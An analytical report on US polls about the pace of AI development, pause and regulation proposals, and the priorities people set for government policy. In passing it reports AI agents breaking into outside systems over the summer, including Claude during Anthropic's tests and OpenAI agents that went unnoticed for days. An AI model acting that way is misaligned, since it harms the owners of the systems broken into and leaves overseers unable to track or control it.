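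The longest series is from Pew Research Center (2026), which asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. Nearly all of that rise came in the months after the release of ChatGPT, from 38% in December 2022 to 52% by August 2023. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports growing concern among younger people, but the national share has stayed between 50% and 52% since August 2023.

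Other repeated polls do show concern about AI rising over the past year. In March, 55% of the adults Quinnipiac polled expected AI to harm them more than it helped them in daily life, up 11 points from April 2025, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). In Gallup's annual survey with Bentley University, nearly 4 in 10 chose "more harm than good" in 2026, up from 31% a year earlier, Semafor reports. In the same survey, Gallup (2026) found that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 73% in 2025.

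Quinnipiac's level is much higher than Gallup's partly because Gallup offers a middle option, that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which more than half of its respondents have chosen in some years. The changes within each series are more informative than the levels, and Gallup's series goes back further than Quinnipiac's. The share of Gallup's respondents who saw more harm than good was 40% in 2023, fell over the next two years, and returned to about its 2023 level in 2026. Pew's figures fit this pattern fairly well, with a slight dip to 50% in 2025 and a return to 52%. Some of Quinnipiac's 11-point rise may likewise have been a return from unusually low concern in spring 2025, though Pew's dip was much too small to account for all of it.

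Views of the institutions involved changed less. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults with little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62% in August 2024 to 67% in February 2026. The share with little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly was 59% both times.

All of these readings, except possibly Gallup's, predate OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July, so they can't show how people reacted to the summer's events. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey has the best design for measuring change because it re-interviewed mostly the same people, which removes much of the noise that comes from drawing a new sample. But its second round of interviews ended on 19 July, two days before the disclosure.

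Two later surveys suggest that concern did grow. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 30% of Americans described themselves as angry about AI in August, up from 19% in late 2024, though some or all of that increase could have come before the summer. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a better-timed poll, taken from 18 to 21 September, after the break-ins and Amodei's essay. It ended three days before AP-NORC's interviews began.

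So concern about AI was probably higher when AP-NORC conducted its poll than it had been in the spring. The poll can't show how much of the 64% reflects that increase, because AP-NORC has no spring figure for comparison. Asking the same question again, with the same three answers and the same reference to the United States, would show any change most clearly.

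## Whether "too fast" means people want a slowdown

People who say AI is developing too fast may mean that schools, employers and lawmakers can't keep up with it, that AI companies should slow down, or that a law should make them slow down. These views often go together, but a person can hold one without the others. Someone who thinks society is falling behind might prefer to spend more on retraining workers and leave the companies alone, while someone who wants the companies to slow down might not trust Congress to write the rules. AP-NORC asked only about the pace, so the 64% who said "too fast" could include people with all three views, in unknown proportions.

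Other pollsters did ask what companies or the government should do.

### Slowing down or stopping

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* came out on 18 September, six days before AP-NORC's first interview. Its main finding was that most Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. But they were optimistic about AI's contribution to science, which may be partly why they didn't want to stop it.

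Quinnipiac University asked adults a similar question and published the results on 30 September. It gave them four options for what AI companies in the United States should do. Slowing down was the most popular, at 47%, and another 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or gave no opinion.

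In Quinnipiac's poll, 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop, 13 points more than the share who told AP-NORC that the pace was too fast. If many of AP-NORC's respondents had only been remarking on the speed, one would expect Quinnipiac's figure to be lower than 64%. Part of the gap probably comes from the format, since at least two of Quinnipiac's four options meant going slower and one of them gave safety as a reason. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that few of the 64% want companies to do anything differently.

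That question was about what companies should do, not whether anyone should force them to do it. Quinnipiac also asked about requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", which 86% supported and 9% opposed. A legal requirement was more popular than a slowdown. However, the requirement was for safety, with slower development as a possible side effect, and few people object to safety standards when no specific standards are described.

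The December 2025 Fox News poll shows more clearly that wanting caution differs from wanting a law. In that poll, 8 in 10 registered voters preferred careful development to rapid advancement. According to Balara, the question linked careful development with managing potential risks to the United States, and rapid advancement with staying ahead of countries like China. The word "careful" surely increased support for that option. The poll had a sample of 1,001 voters and a margin of error of 3 points.

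The same voters disagreed about who should oversee AI: 28% chose the tech industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about 1 in 10 wanted no regulation at all. The three government options add up to 61%, so if 80% wanted careful development, at least 19% wanted it but didn't choose any part of the government to oversee AI. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that by May, 77% of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. That might reflect a shift towards federal action, but it is also easier to call an issue urgent than to choose who should be in charge of it.

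### Support for a pause depends on the alternative

Polls on pausing or banning AI development have produced very different results, mainly, it seems, because they offered different alternatives. The best example is the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. One question offered a choice between no regulation and a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. The ban won by 63% to 17%. Another question offered a milder alternative to the ban, mandatory safety standards, and the ban lost by 66% to 21%. The institute interprets the 63% as a rejection of unregulated AI more than a call for prohibition, which seems right.

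Three other polls asked about pausing or banning AI work. In the winter of 2025–26, the Searchlight Institute, a Democratic think tank, asked about a ban on further AI research, according to an article that The Greek Courier (2026) reposted. In September, Politico asked more than 2,000 adults about a pause, and Landymore (2026) reports their answers in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. The same month, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill that would combine a pause with a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human thinking and can resist being shut down. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported the Data for Progress results.

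| Poll | Option that stops development | Alternative | For stopping | For the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searchlight, winter 2025–26 | Ban on further research | Regulation | 18% | 62% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Ban on more powerful systems until research proves them safe | Mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated | Slow down (and two other options) | 30% | 47% |
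| Searchlight, winter 2025–26 | Ban on further research | Unregulated development | 30% | 34% |
| Politico, September | Pause development now | Keep building, because of the benefits | 48% | 40% of Trump voters, 28% of Harris voters |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Ban on more powerful systems until research proves them safe | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Data for Progress, September | Pause until a new regulator sets rules, plus a permanent ban on superintelligence | None (support or oppose) | 68% | 25% |

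In the first three rows, people could choose to regulate AI or slow it down, and at most 30% wanted to stop it. In the other four rows, they had neither option, and support for stopping ranged from 30% to 68%. Much of the support for a pause therefore seems to come from people who would accept regulation or a slowdown instead.

Support for a ban also depends on its details. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the AI Policy Institute's ban and 30% chose Searchlight's. The institute's ban had a clear end point and applied only to systems more powerful than today's, while Searchlight's would have stopped research. The institute also asked several months later, after Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model in April because of the model's hacking ability. Some of the 33-point gap could be a change in opinion, but opinion rarely moves that much in half a year, so the wording probably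 explains most of it.

Politico and Data for Progress polled in the same month, but their results were 20 points apart. Politico's question mentioned the benefits of powerful AI as an argument for continuing development. The Data for Progress question covered two measures at once, so voters who liked only one had to accept or reject both. Polls by advocacy groups also tend to find more support. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against building superintelligence, found that just under two-thirds of adults favored an immediate pause until developers prove AI safe. Its figure may be accurate for the question it asked, but Politico's 48% is a better guide to how much support a pause would have once its opponents had made their case.

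### What people would give up

Pollsters often try to make these questions tougher by adding that safety would slow AI progress, and most people still support it. Besides Quinnipiac's 86%, The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* reports that 77% of respondents to a 2025 Axios Harris poll wanted companies to get AI right even if that took longer, while 23% favored rapid advances. Demand Progress' *Instead of Listening to Americans* cites a Gallup finding that 80% wanted the government to put AI safety first even if that meant slower development. In Demand Progress' own poll, 57% of voters wanted more government oversight even if it slowed progress.

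Most people can accept slower progress in these questions without giving up anything they want, because they already think AI is moving too fast. A real test would mention something they value that a slowdown could put at risk, such as new medicines or the American lead over China.

Results are mixed when polls ask about competition with China. In the Searchlight poll, roughly two-thirds wanted the government to regulate AI for safety and privacy even if that slowed American development compared with China's. Voters in Fox's poll chose care over staying ahead of China by four to one. But Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes Politico's finding that people were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind. Yet 63% of the same respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

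Politico stated the downside most bluntly, asking people to accept that the United States might fall behind. Fox presented China as a reason to hurry, which voters could easily set aside in favor of being careful, and Searchlight asked about a smaller lead in exchange for safety and privacy rules. The polls also differ in their samples and dates, so they can't isolate the effect of mentioning China. But they suggest that support for a slowdown is broad when China isn't the focus of the question and much weaker when losing to China is the stated consequence.

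An international agreement could reduce that drawback by slowing other countries down too. The closest proposal the AI Policy Institute tested was coordinating with allies on safety standards, which 55% supported and 26% opposed. Each of its three proposals for testing AI models at home got more support, perhaps because an agreement among allies would not slow China. The nearest equivalent to licensing was a formal safety review like the one for new drugs, which respondents preferred to a light-touch approach by 68% to 20%.

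### The proposals in Washington

The most restrictive proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the bill that Data for Progress asked about. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September. According to Sanders' office in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules, and direct the United States to seek international agreements. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

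Amodei's plan is much milder. On 30 November, eleven weeks after calling for a slowdown, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation with five elements:

- risk assessments by frontier developers
- testing and auditing
- outside evaluators inside the companies
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement
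- pacing of the most advanced AI development

*Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) explains that the speed limit would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait and has delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely.

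The plan is closer to the slowdown that 47% of people in Quinnipiac's poll wanted than to the stop that 30% wanted. But the September polls were too early to include questions about the plan, and many people who call the pace too fast may be worried about something it wouldn't change. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks. A 90-day wait before a new model can help build the next one would at best delay those losses slightly.

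David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), repeating the charge from September. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) had answered an earlier version of it in August by pointing out that plenty of industries do well under safety regulation. (The DMV is the office where Americans get their driver's licenses.)

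Sacks also has an argument about China that doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives. In July, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 performed strongly, he wrote that "permissionless innovation is how America won the internet" and that the country could win in AI the same way, handling specific risks as they arise. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's proposal, five weeks earlier, that the government should be able to block any frontier model that fails independent safety tests. The public seems to be closer to Anthropic on testing. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 71% of voters supported mandatory safety testing before release and 13% opposed it, but the question didn't mention China, on which Sacks's whole argument rests.

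The capture charge is harder to assess. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei published the plan, so investors apparently didn't expect it to hurt the company. That fits Sacks's account, though one morning's trading is weak evidence. But by delaying its own next model, Anthropic loses time that its rivals can use. Some people who want regulation share part of Sacks's suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed in September that unrestrained competition was dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) wrote in the conservative magazine National Review that the November proposals had received a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

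Most of the public doesn't trust the people who run these companies either. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in them. But only 26% of Politico's respondents thought AI leaders' warnings about human extinction were a marketing stunt. Many people seem to take the warnings seriously without trusting those who give them, so Amodei's support for a law may not make it more popular.

### Whether the poll is a mandate

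The main argument for reading AP-NORC's result as a mandate to slow down is that it fits well with other polls. CBS found most people in favor of slowing down, Quinnipiac found 77% for slowing or stopping, and none of the polls above found a majority for faster or unregulated development. The mood also doesn't look like a brief reaction to the September news. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as the 55% in March, before the summer's break-ins.

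A 14-day wait, a 90-day wait, a licensing system and an indefinite pause would all slow AI down, but the public clearly doesn't support them equally. An official who cited the 64% to support the Sanders bill would be ignoring the polls in which most people preferred something milder. The 64% is good evidence that most adults are unhappy with the current pace, but weak evidence that they support any particular law.

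Skeptics can go further and argue that respondents didn't have to give up anything to say "too fast". The Politico poll suggests that much of the support for a slowdown disappears when people consider falling behind China. Politicians have also been cautious. *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reports that many possible Democratic presidential candidates avoided the question when Axios asked them in August about Sanders's push for a pause. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez leads a House bill for a moratorium on data centers, but her chief of staff declined to comment on halting AI technology. Ro Khanna instead backed a pause on building data centers in parts of three states.

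Those answers came three weeks before Amodei called for a slowdown, when fewer people publicly supported one, and politicians may have been thinking of donors as much as voters. The point about costs is stronger, but it counts against a pause much more than against regulation. Two-thirds of the voters polled by the AI Policy Institute chose mandatory standards over a ban, and only 8% preferred no regulation to standards. The voters also preferred, by 65% to 22%, that government review of the most capable models be required rather than voluntary.

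## What people want the government to put first

AP-NORC asked only in broad terms what the government should do about AI, giving respondents six possible aims for US policy and asking how important each should be. The table shows the share of adults who called each aim "extremely" or "very" important, as Ortutay and Sanders report it. The party comparisons combine their account with Labow's.

| Aim | Share of adults | Democrats and Republicans |
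|---|---|---|
| Keeping AI under human control | About 8 in 10 | Similar |
| Protecting US workers | About 8 in 10 | Similar |
| Minimizing environmental harm | A majority | Democrats higher |
| Growing the US economy | A majority | Republicans higher |
| Promoting technological innovation | About half | Similar |
| Competing with countries like China | Slightly fewer than for innovation | Republicans higher |

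According to Labow, the parties differ more on two aims, the environment and competition. Ortutay and Sanders also report a gap on the economy, which was presumably smaller.

"Similar" leaves room for modest differences. September's margins of error were 4.3 points for Democrats and 4.7 for Republicans, so the margin for the gap between them is

√(4.3² + 4.7²) = 6.4 percentage points

for results near 50%, and about 5 points for results near 80%. The parties could differ by a few points on human control or on workers and the poll would not reliably detect it. The 22-point gap on pace is far outside that range.

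Many Republicans want the government to keep AI under human control but don't think it is developing too fast. If about 80% of them rated control highly and 54% said "too fast", at least 26% must have rated control highly without saying "too fast". Republicans are also less alarmed about AI in general. In YouGov's poll of 18–21 September, 29% of them called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 53% of Democrats. Many Republicans probably see human control as a sensible precaution, whatever they think of the danger.

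Competition with China came last of the six, although it was Trump's main reason for refusing a slowdown. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told Ortutay and Sanders that she didn't see why China's work on AI should stop Americans from being "more humane" about their own. She also wanted protection for children, teenagers and privacy. None of the six aims covers those, so the ratings don't measure how much people care about them.

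### Rating and ranking

AP-NORC's respondents rated each of the six aims separately, so someone could call them all extremely important without saying which to give up if two conflicted. A ranking question makes people put the aims in order. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart used a well-known ranking question from the 1970s onwards, which listed four national goals, such as fighting rising prices and protecting free speech, and asked people for their first and second choices.

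AP-NORC probably showed the aims in random order, as it did with a list of possible threats to the country in a February survey (AP-NORC, 2026). Random order prevents an aim from benefiting from its place on the list, but it doesn't make respondents choose among them.

The high ratings add up quickly. Counting each "majority" as only 50% and competition with China as about 45%, the six shares come to

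80 + 80 + 50 + 50 + 50 + 45 = 355%,

so the average respondent rated at least three and a half of the six aims highly. The top and bottom of the list also overlap. If 80% rated human control highly and 45% rated competition highly, at least 25% of adults did both, because the two shares add up to 125%. That is more than half of the people who care a lot about competing with China. A politician who wants to restrain AI and one who wants to race China could both claim these people as supporters, and the poll gives no way to settle which of them is right.

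Ratings are still a decent guide to the order of people's priorities. In *The Measurement of Values in Surveys* (1985), Duane Alwin and Jon Krosnick used a national survey in which some respondents rated the qualities they want in a child and others ranked them. The overall order was much the same either way, though the two methods gave different results for how the qualities related to one another in people's minds. By analogy, human control and protecting workers would probably still come near the top if AP-NORC had asked for a ranking, but the distances between the aims could change a lot, and one of the top two might come out well ahead of the other.

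Pollsters also differ in which answers they add together. AP-NORC counts only "extremely" and "very" important. Quinnipiac University reported in September that 91% of adults thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, a figure that combines 74% who said "very" with 17% who said "somewhat". The same difference probably explains much of an apparent conflict over China. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), which reprinted a Bloomberg report, 69% of Quinnipiac's respondents considered staying ahead of China important. AP-NORC's figure for competing with China was under half. People who think competition matters somewhat are probably counted only in Quinnipiac's figure.

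### Choosing between safety and innovation

Quinnipiac also made people choose. It interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, the first four of AP-NORC's five days, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that 81% said safety was more important than staying at the forefront of AI innovation, while 14% put innovation first.

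About half of AP-NORC's respondents rated innovation as highly important, but when the other poll asked people to choose between innovation and safety, 81% chose safety, almost six times the share that chose innovation. Combining the two polls, at least three in ten adults rate innovation highly but would still put safety first, since groups of 50% and 81% must overlap by at least 31 percentage points. That is most of the people who rate innovation highly.

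Other wordings produced similar results. Balara reported in May that 80% of registered voters in a Fox News poll put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, while 19% chose the reverse. *Trump and AI* (2026), a one-page set of results from 15 and 16 September, has safety ahead by 76% to 12%, with 11% not sure. That survey covered 1,007 likely voters recruited through web panels and had a margin of error of 4 points. Quinnipiac's result deserves much more weight because the *Trump and AI* document names neither its pollster nor its sponsor.

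The anonymous survey breaks the choice down by party, which helps check AP-NORC's finding that Democrats and Republicans value innovation about equally. Democrats chose safety over innovation by 80% to 10%, independents by 77% to 10%, and Republicans by 73% to 18%. If the figures are sound, Republicans favor innovation slightly more than Democrats do, but the eight-point difference is small compared with the parties' disagreement over pace.

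A forced choice shows which goal people put first, but not how strongly they prefer it. People who put safety first might accept a month's delay to a new model but not a year's, so the four-to-one and six-to-one margins are a poor guide to how much innovation they would sacrifice.

People are also more willing to give up innovation than a lead over China. Claims Journal notes that Quinnipiac's results leave unclear how people would rank competition with China against safety. Change Research, a polling firm that works mainly for progressive clients, had asked 2,702 registered voters about a version of that choice from 3 to 7 April. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority preferred stricter regulation even when the question said the United States might lose its lead as a result. Politico's respondents were split in September on whether to slow down and potentially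 fall behind, and Goddard reports that Trump's voters in particular wanted to keep the lead.

The two polls may differ because one was about rules and the other about speed. A voter can support stricter rules and still hope that American companies stay ahead, but that's harder to hope for under a deliberate slowdown. The difference could also come from the months between the two polls or from Change Research's wording. Neither result contradicts AP-NORC's finding that competition is a lower priority than human control.

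### What "human control" could mean

Labow uses the phrase "keeping AI under human control" without defining it, and so do Ortutay and Sanders. AP-NORC apparently left respondents to decide what it meant. Respondents could have had several quite different things in mind, and a government could achieve some of them but not others.

After a summer of break-ins by AI agents, many people probably thought of AI systems that act against people's wishes. Ron Theusch, the truck driver from Minnesota, brought up the robots in *Terminator*. The September CBS News poll showed that this kind of fear is widespread. Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25% were not.

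Only 38% were "very" concerned, though, and 35% were "somewhat" concerned. Since 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll rate human control highly, roughly four in ten or more do so without being very concerned about survival. One reason is that people can want a precaution against something they consider unlikely, as when they buy fire insurance. Another is that many weren't thinking about survival at all.

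It isn't obvious what losing control would mean, even in the summer's incidents. When Claude broke into outside systems during Anthropic's tests, people had set the model's goal but had lost track of where it was pursuing that goal.

A more everyday meaning is that people, rather than software, should make important decisions. Rutgers University found that fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI alone decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier medical procedure. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% didn't want AI used at all.

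Several questions in Quinnipiac University's March poll point the same way:

- 80% would be unwilling to have an AI program as their direct supervisor, assigning their tasks and schedules, and 15% would be willing.
- 81% would want both AI and a human to read their medical scans, even if it were proven that the AI was more accurate. Another 14% would rely only on the human and 3% only on the AI.
- 51% opposed letting the military use AI to select targets, and 36% supported it.

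All of these objections can apply even to a perfectly obedient AI system, because employers, hospitals and armies decide how much to delegate to it. The remedy would be a rule about who signs off on a decision, which has little to do with preventing an agent from escaping a test environment. Support for human control also depended on the setting. Hardly anyone wanted AI alone to read a scan, but more than a third were comfortable with the military using AI to pick targets, perhaps because they assumed that an officer would approve each one.

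Control can also mean being able to turn a system off. In June, the AI Policy Institute found that 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. That demand is more specific than "human control", and engineers could build something to meet it. But an off switch only helps if someone realizes in time that they need it, and in July OpenAI didn't know for days that its agents were behind the break-in.

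All of these meanings assume that the people in control have good intentions. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. Human control in the literal sense does nothing to prevent the first danger, since a criminal or a hostile government would want an obedient system. So it matters a great deal which humans are in charge. In May, CBS News (2026) found that 78% of adults thought AI companies were trying to give themselves more power, and in September 74% told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in those companies' leaders.

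These respondents might not be satisfied with leaving companies to keep AI under control. On 29 September, the day after AP-NORC's last interview, Trump announced an agreement with technology executives under which the AI industry would police its own safety. Claims Journal reports that the executives accepted voluntary measures, including third-party safety assessments and stricter internal controls, in place of new federal rules. AP-NORC had asked how important human control should be to the *government*. Someone who rated it highly could see the agreement as a reasonable first step or as the government handing its job to the companies, and the poll doesn't show which view is more common. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent standards, which suggests that the second is.

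About one in five adults said it was less than very important for the government to keep AI under human control, which is a little surprising, since few people would say that AI should escape human control. Some may doubt that AI could ever do so. Others may care about control but not expect the government to be good at it, given that two-thirds of respondents told Pew in February that they had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI.

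### Protecting workers and expecting job losses

Workers and human control tied as the top aims in AP-NORC's ratings, but a tie between ratings can conceal a preference. *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, reports that when voters were asked whether economic disruption or AI escaping human control worried them more, they leaned towards economic disruption. That covers more than jobs, so this isn't quite the choice between AP-NORC's top two aims.

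A high rating for protecting workers also doesn't measure how many people fear job losses. Someone who expects AI to create plenty of work might still want the government to look after the people it displaces, while someone who expects heavy losses might think the government shouldn't interfere. AP-NORC's published summary covers only the priority, so evidence on expectations has to come from other pollsters.

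Three of the pollsters have asked the question more than once. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers its annual survey, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults in late June, and Quinnipiac asked 1,397 adults in March. The table shows the share of respondents who expect AI to reduce jobs. The last row instead shows the share of workers concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete.

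| Pollster | Subject of the question | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Number of US jobs over the next 10 years | 73% (2025) | 79% |
| Pew Research Center | Number of US jobs over the next 20 years | 64% (August 2024) | 71% (June) |
| Quinnipiac University | Job opportunities for people, no period given | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March) |
| Quinnipiac University, employed adults | Their own job becoming obsolete | 21% (April 2025) | 30% (March) |

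The three measures of expected job losses are closer than they look. Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, and 14% chose it in June. Excluding them and the 1% who didn't answer, the share expecting fewer jobs was 83%, slightly above Gallup's 79%. Pew also asked about a longer period, which may explain some of the difference because it allows more time for losses. By all three measures, a large majority expects AI to reduce the number of jobs, and very few expect it to increase them (5% in Pew's poll and 7% in Quinnipiac's).

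All three pollsters recorded a rise, but Quinnipiac's was the fastest, at 14 points in eleven months. Six of those points came from people who had expected more job opportunities, six from people who had expected little difference, and two from people without an opinion. In Pew's poll, the share expecting more jobs didn't change, and the rise came mostly from people who had thought AI wouldn't make much difference. Gallup's increase is partly a recovery, because its figure had slipped from 75% to 73%. The direction is well established, but Quinnipiac's poll alone would exaggerate how fast opinion has moved.

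Quinnipiac and Pew interviewed people before OpenAI's July disclosure, so the growing pessimism about jobs must have had some other cause, such as layoffs in the news, tools people had started using at work, or companies' predictions.

Workers are much less worried about their own jobs than about job opportunities in general. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 71% of white-collar and 73% of blue-collar workers expected fewer job opportunities, but only 30% of employed adults were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, including 10% who were very concerned. Another 69% were not concerned. The rise from 21% to 30% is probably real, since it is about twice the 4.3-point margin of error for the 800 workers in the sample.

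Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, said people seem more willing to predict a tougher job market than to picture themselves losing out in it. Some may well be fooling themselves, but the two answers are consistent. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone who expected fewer jobs would be right, and so would nine out of ten workers who thought their own job was safe.

Much of the support for protecting workers therefore probably comes from people who are thinking of someone else, perhaps their children or a neighbor. Theusch is in the minority in expecting to lose his own job, in his case to self-driving trucks. Gallup's figures show why a driver might have become more anxious. The share of Americans who think AI drives a car worse than people do has fallen seven points since 2023, the largest drop for any task Gallup asked about, although Americans on the whole still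 think humans are better drivers.

In the May CBS News poll, 78% also said AI companies and developers were trying to replace human workers. Respondents could say yes to each of four possible motives, so this is another rating rather than a ranking. A majority agreed with each one, including 68% who said the companies wanted to make tasks easier for people and 71% who said they wanted to make scientific and medical advances. Some respondents may have agreed with whatever they were asked, but more saw replacing workers as a motive than making tasks easier.

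These polls don't specify what form the protection should take. It could mean retraining, more generous unemployment pay, taxes on automation, limits on how employers monitor their staff, or a ban on driverless trucks. Democrats and Republicans gave the aim similar ratings, but that doesn't settle which policies to adopt. Theusch's representative in Congress could vote for a retraining program and against any restriction on driverless trucks, and still claim to be following AP-NORC's result.

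### Economic growth

AP-NORC treated protecting workers and growing the economy as separate aims, and the public seems to separate them too. In a poll of 1,001 registered voters from 17 to 20 April, Fox News (2026) found that 56% thought AI hurt job creation in the United States and 21% thought it helped. Fewer voters, 42%, thought it hurt the national economy, while 27% thought it helped. At least 14% of voters therefore thought AI was bad for job creation but didn't think it was bad for the economy. These views are compatible, because companies can produce more with fewer people.

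The parties agree about workers but not about growth. Different expectations of AI may explain part of this, because people who think AI can grow the economy should be more likely to favor that aim. But in a 2025 survey by the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago, 38% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to hurt the economy more than help it, and a six-point gap is too small to explain a large difference in priorities. Republicans may also rate economic growth higher than Democrats do whatever the subject. AP-NORC would need to ask the same question about another industry to find out.

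### Environmental harm

AP-NORC has better evidence on how opinion has changed about the environment than about any other aim. It ran a separate survey with EPIC from 7 to 24 July, two months before the September poll. AP-NORC's *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* (2026) reports that 53% of adults were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% in 2025. The share who expected AI to do the environment more harm than good rose from 33% to 47%.

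The survey had 3,424 respondents and a margin of error of 2.2 points, so chance can't explain increases of 12 and 14 points. Its sample was less purely random than the September poll's, because AP-NORC combined AmeriSpeak members with people from an opt-in panel. The share of adults under 30 who were highly concerned rose especially sharply, from 38% to 60%, and Pew found opt-in samples least accurate for young adults. The increase among them is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

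The party gap on this aim may be fairly new. In 2025, EPIC asked how concerned people were about the environmental impact of several industries, including AI. Democrats were more concerned than Republicans about all of them, but the gap was smallest for AI, at 13 points. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that Democrats have driven much of the increase in concern since then. If so, the gap has widened within a year, and AI's environmental impact has become more like other environmental issues, on which the parties have disagreed for decades.

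The parties are much closer on data centers. In the July survey, most Americans in both parties supported making data centers pay for upgrades to the electric grid, requiring them to use clean energy, and limiting how many new ones companies can build. In September, 72% of respondents told Quinnipiac they would oppose a new data center in their community, up from 65% in March.

Geography could be one reason for the agreement. Ramakrishnan and Sanders cite a Pew analysis that found that 87% of existing data centers are in urban areas but most new ones are planned for rural areas, where more Republicans live. In EPIC's 2025 survey, 16% of rural residents expected AI to help the economy more than hurt it, compared with 26% of urban residents.

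People's reasons for opposing data centers also go beyond the environment. Opponents in Quinnipiac's March poll could choose more than one of three reasons, and 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. A Republican who is angry about the electric bill might well want to stop a data center but give "minimizing environmental harm" a low rating. None of AP-NORC's six aims concerned energy prices, so its environmental result probably understates how many people, particularly Republicans, want the government to act on data centers.

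## Why Democrats and Republicans differ on pace

Labow reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans think AI is developing too fast, a gap of 22 points. Both groups include leaners. The margin of error for the gap is about 6 points at these percentages, slightly below the 6.4 points worked out above. The true gap is probably between 16 and 28 points, which is too large to be due to chance.

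A majority among Republicans is likely, but the poll doesn't establish one. AP-NORC's margin of error for Republicans is 4.7 points, which gives a range of 49.3% to 58.7%. For Democrats, the bottom of the range is about 72%.

Labow gives no figure for independents. An estimate based on July's weighted party shares is about 61%, which would put independents between the parties and a little nearer the Republicans, but it could easily be off by seven points.

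Some Republicans who didn't say "too fast" still worry about AI. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque, told Ortutay and Sanders that people would overuse AI and that it could make them lazy and weaken personal connections. But she expected AI to keep progressing whatever happened, "so the speed doesn't really bother me."

### Whether the gap widened over the summer

YouGov published party figures for its own pace question twice in the months before the AP-NORC poll.

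| Poll | Democrats: too fast | Independents: too fast | Republicans: too fast | Gap between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 71% | 59% | 66% | 5 points |
| YouGov, 25–27 July | 68% | 65% | 56% | 12 points |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 76% | Not published | 54% | 22 points |

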